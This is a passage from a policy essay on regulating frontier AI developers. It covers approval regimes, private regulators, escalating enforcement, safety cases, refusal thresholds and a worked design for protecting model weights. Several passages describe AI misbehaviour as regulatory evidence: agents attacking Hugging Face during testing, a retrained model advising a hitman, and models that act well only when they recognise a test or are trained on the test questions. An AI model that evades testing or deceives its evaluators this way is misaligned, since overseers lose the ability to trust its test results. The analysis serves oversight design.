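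In the delegation model, this difference in priorities would be enough to make the two governments choose different rules. In one example, a developer wants 0.3 less precaution than either government. A government that considers too little precaution four times as bad as too much should set a minimum of 0.6, while one that considers too much precaution four times as bad as too little should set it at 0.15. The first minimum is four times as high as the second, even though both governments distrust the developer equally and act sensibly on their own priorities.

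California's response appears stricter than Trump's accord, even though the executive order counts 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies as Californian, which might have been a reason for leniency. The comparison makes California look slightly better than it should, because Trump's accord has been signed, while California's recommendations still face lobbying from the companies.

A lack of money and experts may also have played a part. Axios cites an estimate that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, has a budget of $15 million but needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan. A government with so few experts can't write or enforce demanding technical rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because California is also short of experts and proposed to license private ones.

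### Congress after the November elections

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law by the time of the elections, although senators had introduced bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would require developers of advanced models to take part in a federal testing programme before release. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced another that would let people sue AI companies over harmful products. Together the bills would increase verification and punishment. Neither was a response to the events of 2026, and both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them.

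The new Congress will be more favourable to AI regulation. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports strict rules, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 House Republicans.

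Wiblin thinks Congress has the votes to override a veto only for modest measures, such as requiring developers to protect model weights from Chinese theft before training more powerful models. He is less confident about incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Congress could also put money for the federal testing centre into a defence bill that Trump would find hard to veto, or question company staff under oath. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the House and promises to introduce AI safety legislation.

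Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. Like the older surveys, this polling doesn't show which kind of rule people want.

Wiblin expects a more specific demand to emerge after a worse incident, such as an AI attack that disabled critical infrastructure. More legislators would then join the debate, most of them knowing less about the subject, and they would need a message voters could grasp at once. He guesses it would be "ban superintelligence". To enforce such a ban, officials would have to define which training runs were illegal, and this definition would be a prescriptive rule on the largest decision a developer makes.

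This forecast comes from someone who wants much stricter rules, and most of the disasters in other industries ended differently. But Britain waited more than two years for Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, and Congress took 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash to change aircraft certification. Those delays gave experts time to find out what had gone wrong and to argue for alternatives to the obvious prohibition. Wiblin expects the decisive period after an AI disaster to last only days or weeks.

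## Designs for flexible frontier AI oversight

If legislators have only weeks to act after an AI disaster, they will probably choose from existing designs. Researchers have proposed several that let developers choose their own safeguards. These designs differ mainly in who checks those choices and what happens to a developer that cheats.

### Broad duties first, specific rules later

Schuett and colleagues want legislators to begin with broadly worded duties, such as keeping the risk from frontier systems to an acceptable level, and to make them more specific as good practice becomes clear. Broad duties alone would rely heavily on developers' judgement, so regulators and outside evaluators would closely monitor how developers met them. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

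Schuett and colleagues examined nine safety practices and asked how specific each requirement could be. Reporting requirements can already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay broad, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model and the developer's own staff usually know it best. Security requirements fall in between, because security depends on the details of each system, but national security agencies have long experience with attackers that many companies have never faced.

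Schuett and colleagues' 2024 proposal depends on seven assumptions. They accept that a regime with more rules might be better if any assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Mostly holds; the break-ins made one risk clearer |
| Many safety practices are new | Holds for controlling agents and detecting deception, less so for protecting weights, where the EU code already lists measures |
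| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly holds, though outside evaluators now do some of the work |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Holds, with more evidence since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Holds; the federal testing centre is still short of money |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested; the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August |
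| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Holds for the largest, doubtful for small ones |

The sixth assumption matters most and has the least evidence to support it. Schuett and colleagues argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one, and that officials can ask independent experts for help. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have written. But American pipeline inspectors struggled to judge risk programmes after years of using checklists, and pipelines are much better understood than AI models. If officials can neither write a rule nor judge a plan, the developer will decide what a broad duty requires.

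Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether developers' bad incentives favour specific rules or broad principles. Specific rules look better if companies cannot be relied on to choose good safeguards. But the same companies may treat specific rules as a box-ticking exercise and game them, which favours principles.

The delegation model suggests a way to choose between full discretion and a fixed rule. Suppose a developer wants 0.4 less precaution than the regulator. Full discretion then produces a loss of 0.16 on the model's scale. A fixed rule produces a loss of about 0.083, plus the square of the amount of precaution the developer's lawyers can remove while obeying the letter of the rule. The fixed rule is better if they can remove less than about 0.28.

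The best type of rule can therefore differ between duties at the same company. A specific rule requiring a developer to encrypt its stored weights is hard to satisfy in form only, because an inspector can confirm the encryption and ask who holds the keys. A developer can much more easily turn a compulsory "security review" into a formality. For that duty, a broad requirement and a sceptical inspector may work better, provided the inspector knows enough to question the right things.

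Coglianese and Crum reach a similar position because AI systems and their uses are so varied. They compare prescriptive rules to guardrails, which can be placed only where the path of the road is known. For example, a ban on using race as an input may not stop a model from discriminating, because it can pick up the same pattern from postcodes. They would instead require firms to keep AI on a "leash" by planning for harms, testing and monitoring their systems, and correcting the problems they find.

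Coglianese and Crum's objection that AI is too varied for specific rules is strongest for the many products that companies build with AI. It is weaker for protecting model weights, which is a similar problem at every frontier developer. Coglianese and Crum also allow prescriptive rules where good practice is obvious. A law could require a chatbot to give contact details for a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm.

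### Permission before release

A government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's plan could insist on approving each model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine this idea by asking what makes approval work for medicines. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual template.

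Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because they need the regulator's permission, and the results help the regulator decide when to refuse it. They also earn most from their newest products, so they have a lasting reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. A frontier developer that expects to release a new model every few months would have the same reason.

But approval needs conditions that frontier AI meets only in part:

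| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A particular molecule | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new software |
| Identifiable firms | A named sponsor applies | The leading developers are well known, the firms that adapt their models less so |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known side effects and large trials | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
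| Visible testing | Regulators and hospitals know about trials | Much of it happens inside the company |
| Visible development | Selling an unlisted drug is difficult | Computing suppliers may notice large training runs but miss small or foreign ones |
| Supporting institutions | Doctors, insurers and courts | Still forming |

The first condition is hard to meet because retraining a model for one task can change its behavior in unrelated areas. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then advised a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. An official who had approved the original model would have known little about the retrained version, and it isn't obvious which changes should require a new application.

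A drug that fails its trials goes unused and rarely hurts anyone, but an AI model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Requiring approval at release would come too late to prevent either danger. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring permission before a large training run instead, but regulators would have no model to test at that stage.

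They consider the biggest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. Their account predates the embedded evaluators, who have made developers' testing more visible. This visibility helps with enforcement, but there is still no large sample of catastrophes.

Even the FDA loses some of its influence after it approves a drug. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26 of them. An AI regulator would therefore need to keep some power over a model after approving it, for example by making the approval expire unless the developer finishes the promised work.

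Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. America's 1906 drug law let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but mostly didn't let them block medicines in advance. The law began to require review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as testing methods improved. A lighter AI regime might develop in the same way, though they acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

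Hadfield proposes such a lighter regime, which could begin before people agree on what counts as safe. Developers would register each frontier model with the government and confidentially disclose its size, training data, test results and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so officials could quickly stop its sale by suspending its registration.

A government would learn more from this than from the New York and Illinois filings, which mainly identify the company. However, its off-switch works through customers, so it wouldn't have stopped an attack by agents in OpenAI's own tests. Developers would also have to trust officials not to misuse a power that could end a model's revenue in a day. Published grounds for suspension and a fast appeal would make it easier for developers to trust them.

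### Competing private regulators

Governments could also license private companies to do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good AI rules, and that self-regulation lets AI companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

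In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government sets an outcome and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer must hire one of them. The private regulator writes the technical requirements, checks compliance and can impose penalties with the government's authority. Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the government maintains quality by suspending or revoking the licences of those that miss the outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract the investment and skilled people that public agencies struggle to get.

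Their example is biological weapons. Licensed private regulators would try to get a model to help with a weapon, and an expert panel would decide whether each regulator's methods justified "high confidence" that the model was safe against such attempts. The panel would judge methods because bioweapon attacks are too rare for a government to license regulators by counting them. For rare catastrophes, this outcome-based design therefore becomes process-based supervision of the private regulators.

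If the panel can't tell a thorough private regulator from a lax one, competition will favor the lax one, because developers will prefer the cheaper and easier regulator, much as plants in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors. Officials could at least compare accident rates for self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples.

The small number of developers makes this worse. With five developers and three private regulators, a regulator with two equal clients would lose half its income if one of them left. If the government revoked one regulator's licence and another regulator then closed, the third would have a monopoly, which would make it hard for officials to punish. Hadfield and Clark recognise that their design needs enough business to support several regulators, and suggest that governments might limit each one's market share.

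California's idea of assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing their own, but it would also remove much of the competition that was supposed to attract investment. For frontier models, that loss is probably acceptable because a lenient check could be disastrous. Regulatory markets look more promising for common uses of AI, such as hiring software, which have many customers and produce results that officials can measure.

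### Escalation after a breach

All these designs need a way to treat an honest developer differently from a dishonest one. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators should usually start with persuasion. If a firm keeps resisting, regulators should move on to warnings, fines, prosecution and finally revoking its licence. The severe penalties make persuasion credible, and a firm that reforms can earn gentler treatment again.

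Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar progression for the rules themselves. Under "enforced self-regulation", a firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. Firms that abuse the arrangement face direct commands instead. New York's requirement that developers write and follow a safety framework resembles enforced self-regulation, except that the state does not approve the framework.

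Coglianese and Crum apply escalation to AI. If a company had a bad record, they would require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of its test results, or official approval of its management plan. A regulator can take these steps with one company without writing new prescriptive rules for the others.

Escalation works only if firms care enough about their future treatment. Suppose a developer gains 6 by hiding a breach, but if discovered would face five years of closer supervision and lose 2 a year. If the chance of discovery is 70%, the expected loss is 7, so hiding the breach isn't worth it. But a developer that expects the AI race to be won within a year may count only the first year's loss of 2, and would then hide the breach even if discovery were certain.

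A regulator also can't start with persuasion when a first offence could be catastrophic. Concealing a theft of model weights should bring a severe response the first time.

Starting gently risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An inspector who spends years persuading the same few companies may find it awkward to punish them. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the power to bring cases themselves. AI developers' secrets make that difficult, but a few outsiders under a confidentiality agreement could still review decisions not to punish.

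### Safety cases and their critics

A regulator needs to see a developer's reasoning to judge whether the developer deserves the discretion it has. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers might submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system, as operators of offshore platforms in British waters have done since the 1990s. The developer breaks the main claim, that the system is safe enough, into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

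*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer could use. It could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. As models become more capable, the first argument fails and developers have to rely on the others, which are harder to support.

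OpenAI made its own safety-case proposal in September 2026. Developers have an obvious reason to favor a system in which they write the safety argument, so its effectiveness as oversight depends heavily on whether an outsider can reject the case and stop the release.

A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

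Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more basic criticism in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence comparing safety cases with other approaches.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The plane had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

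Haddon-Cave still wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. Other defenders reply that the same bias affects a company gathering evidence that it complies with prescriptive rules. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that people writing a safety case search for "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim or its supporting argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one.

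These replies answer the complaint about bias better than the one about missing evidence. A search for defeaters also works best if the searcher wants to find some, and an author who has worked for months towards a release date may not want to. A regulator could require a separate team to write the case against release, and read it alongside the case for release.

### Why not just set a threshold?

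Officials could avoid judging arguments by setting numerical thresholds that a model must meet. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that does this. Developers must keep one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

The standard is easy to understand, and the second limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But a model could answer 25 of 500 forbidden questions and still pass, and whether that matters depends on which questions it answers.

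A higher pass mark wouldn't solve the problem. If a model refuses all 500 questions, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it answers fewer than about 0.6% of similar ones, which could still mean nearly 600 answers per 100,000 requests. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined attacker will look for other kinds.

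A model may also be trained on the test questions, so that it learns the answers without becoming safer. A threshold based on a capability test also stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks, because the score no longer separates a moderately dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Better instructions, extra tools or some retraining can reveal abilities that a simple test misses. Officials who set a threshold therefore have to specify how much effort the tester must make. As they add those details, a rule about results starts to prescribe a method of testing.

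A model that recognises tests causes a different error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of risky situations but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure, and they can't correct it unless they know how often the model recognises a test.

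Catastrophes are too rare to provide a better measure, but quantitative tests still work for narrower purposes. Coglianese and Crum note that a car's AI braking system can be tested in the same way as any other brakes. Security against weight theft is also easier to test than a model's general safety, because everyone can agree on whether the testers obtained a copy of the weights.

### A worked design for protecting weights

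The ideas above can be combined. The following design for preventing the theft of model weights is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

1. *A short fixed floor.* Every frontier developer must encrypt stored weights, keep a register of all copies, have two people approve each new copy, and keep access logs where the people they record can't alter them.
2. *A plan above the floor.* The developer names the attackers it intends to stop, the routes they might take, and the measures that block each route.
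3. *An outside check.* Testers whom the regulator chooses, and pays from a levy on developers, try to steal the weights and inspect the measures in the plan.
4. *Reports.* The developer searches its logs every week. It reports any theft, and any attempt that got past a layer of defence, within 72 hours of first suspecting it.
5. *Discretion that changes.* The developer has less freedom after concealing something and more after a good record.

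The floor is prescriptive because these measures are well understood and a small staff can check them. It limits the developer's discretion without removing it, like the minimum in the delegation model. California's proposed baseline standards could take this form.

Any fixed list will go out of date. The regulator would therefore review every item each year and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it. A developer could replace an item once the testers agreed that the alternative was at least as good. The list would have no automatic expiry date, because that could let companies weaken the floor by delaying its renewal.

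Under this process-based plan, a developer might try to protect itself by promising very little. The design discourages this by requiring the developer to close any route about which it makes no checkable promise. A company that writes only "appropriate controls" for remote access, for example, would have to do without remote access. To address Leveson's objection, the developer would also attach a report in which a separate team argues that the plan would fail.

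Reading these plans takes expertise. If four specialists spend three months on each of five developers' plans, the regulator needs the equivalent of five full-time specialists for this task. A national government can afford that, though hiring them may be difficult. A weak regulator could start with the floor and the reports, and require plans only once it had people who could judge them, since developers would otherwise learn that nobody reads them.

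Because there are few developers, thefts will be too rare to show whose security is better. The outside testers would therefore make 40 small, separate attacks on each developer every year instead of one large one. If a tenth of the attacks they might try would succeed, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one weakness at each developer.

Comparing developers takes longer. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against one developer and 20% against another. After a year, the testers would expect 4 successes against the first and 8 against the second, a difference that could easily be luck. After three years they would expect 12 and 24, a gap that luck would rarely explain. Each developer's security will change over those three years, so the regulator should use the results mainly to get weaknesses fixed.

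The weekly search matters as much as the reporting deadline, since most of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI noticed the breach. Under this design, a developer would report a comparable theft within about ten days if its staff recognised the signs in the logs. The testers could check this by planting harmless traces of a break-in and timing how long the developer took to find them.

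Developers won't report honestly if each report brings a fine. In American aviation, pilots can avoid a penalty for some unintentional violations by reporting them within ten days to NASA, which doesn't enforce the rules. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that reported on time would pay no fine for the weakness it revealed, unless it had known about the weakness and ignored it. It would still have to fix the problem, and victims could still sue. The regulator would fine developers for late, false or missing reports.

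The last part of the design decides how much freedom each developer has:

| | After concealment | Standard | After a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Needs approval before it takes effect | Takes effect at once; the regulator can order changes | As standard, with full review every second year |
| Replacing a floor measure | Not allowed | After the testers agree | On notice, unless the testers object |
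| Test attacks a year | 80, plus a resident inspector | 40 | 40 |

New developers start in the middle column, because a company with no record has given no reason for distrust. An honest mistake doesn't move a developer to the left. If its staff failed to spot a break-in, the regulator might prescribe a better monitoring system but would have no reason to take over the rest of the plan. Concealment casts doubt on everything else the developer has said, so it affects the whole plan and doubles the number of attacks.

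To earn a good record, a developer would need three years in which it reported promptly, fixed the weaknesses that testers found, and noticed most of the traces the testers left. If an absence of reports were enough, the design would reward developers for not reporting. A developer with a good record would still face 40 attacks a year, because a new chief executive or stronger competition could quickly change its behaviour.

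Capture is most likely when officials decide who moves between columns. The inspectors who know a developer best have the most useful information, but they may also have become its friends. A separate panel would therefore make these decisions and publish its reasons. If the panel found that a developer had concealed a theft, the developer would automatically move to the left-hand column for at least two years. This would prevent officials from quietly forgiving a company because it was important to the economy, though it might also make them more reluctant to call something concealment.

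The design would need changes for other hazards. If the hazard were a model deceiving its testers, the regulator would have no comparable floor and would have to rely more on the plan and the outside check, the parts that demand the most expertise.
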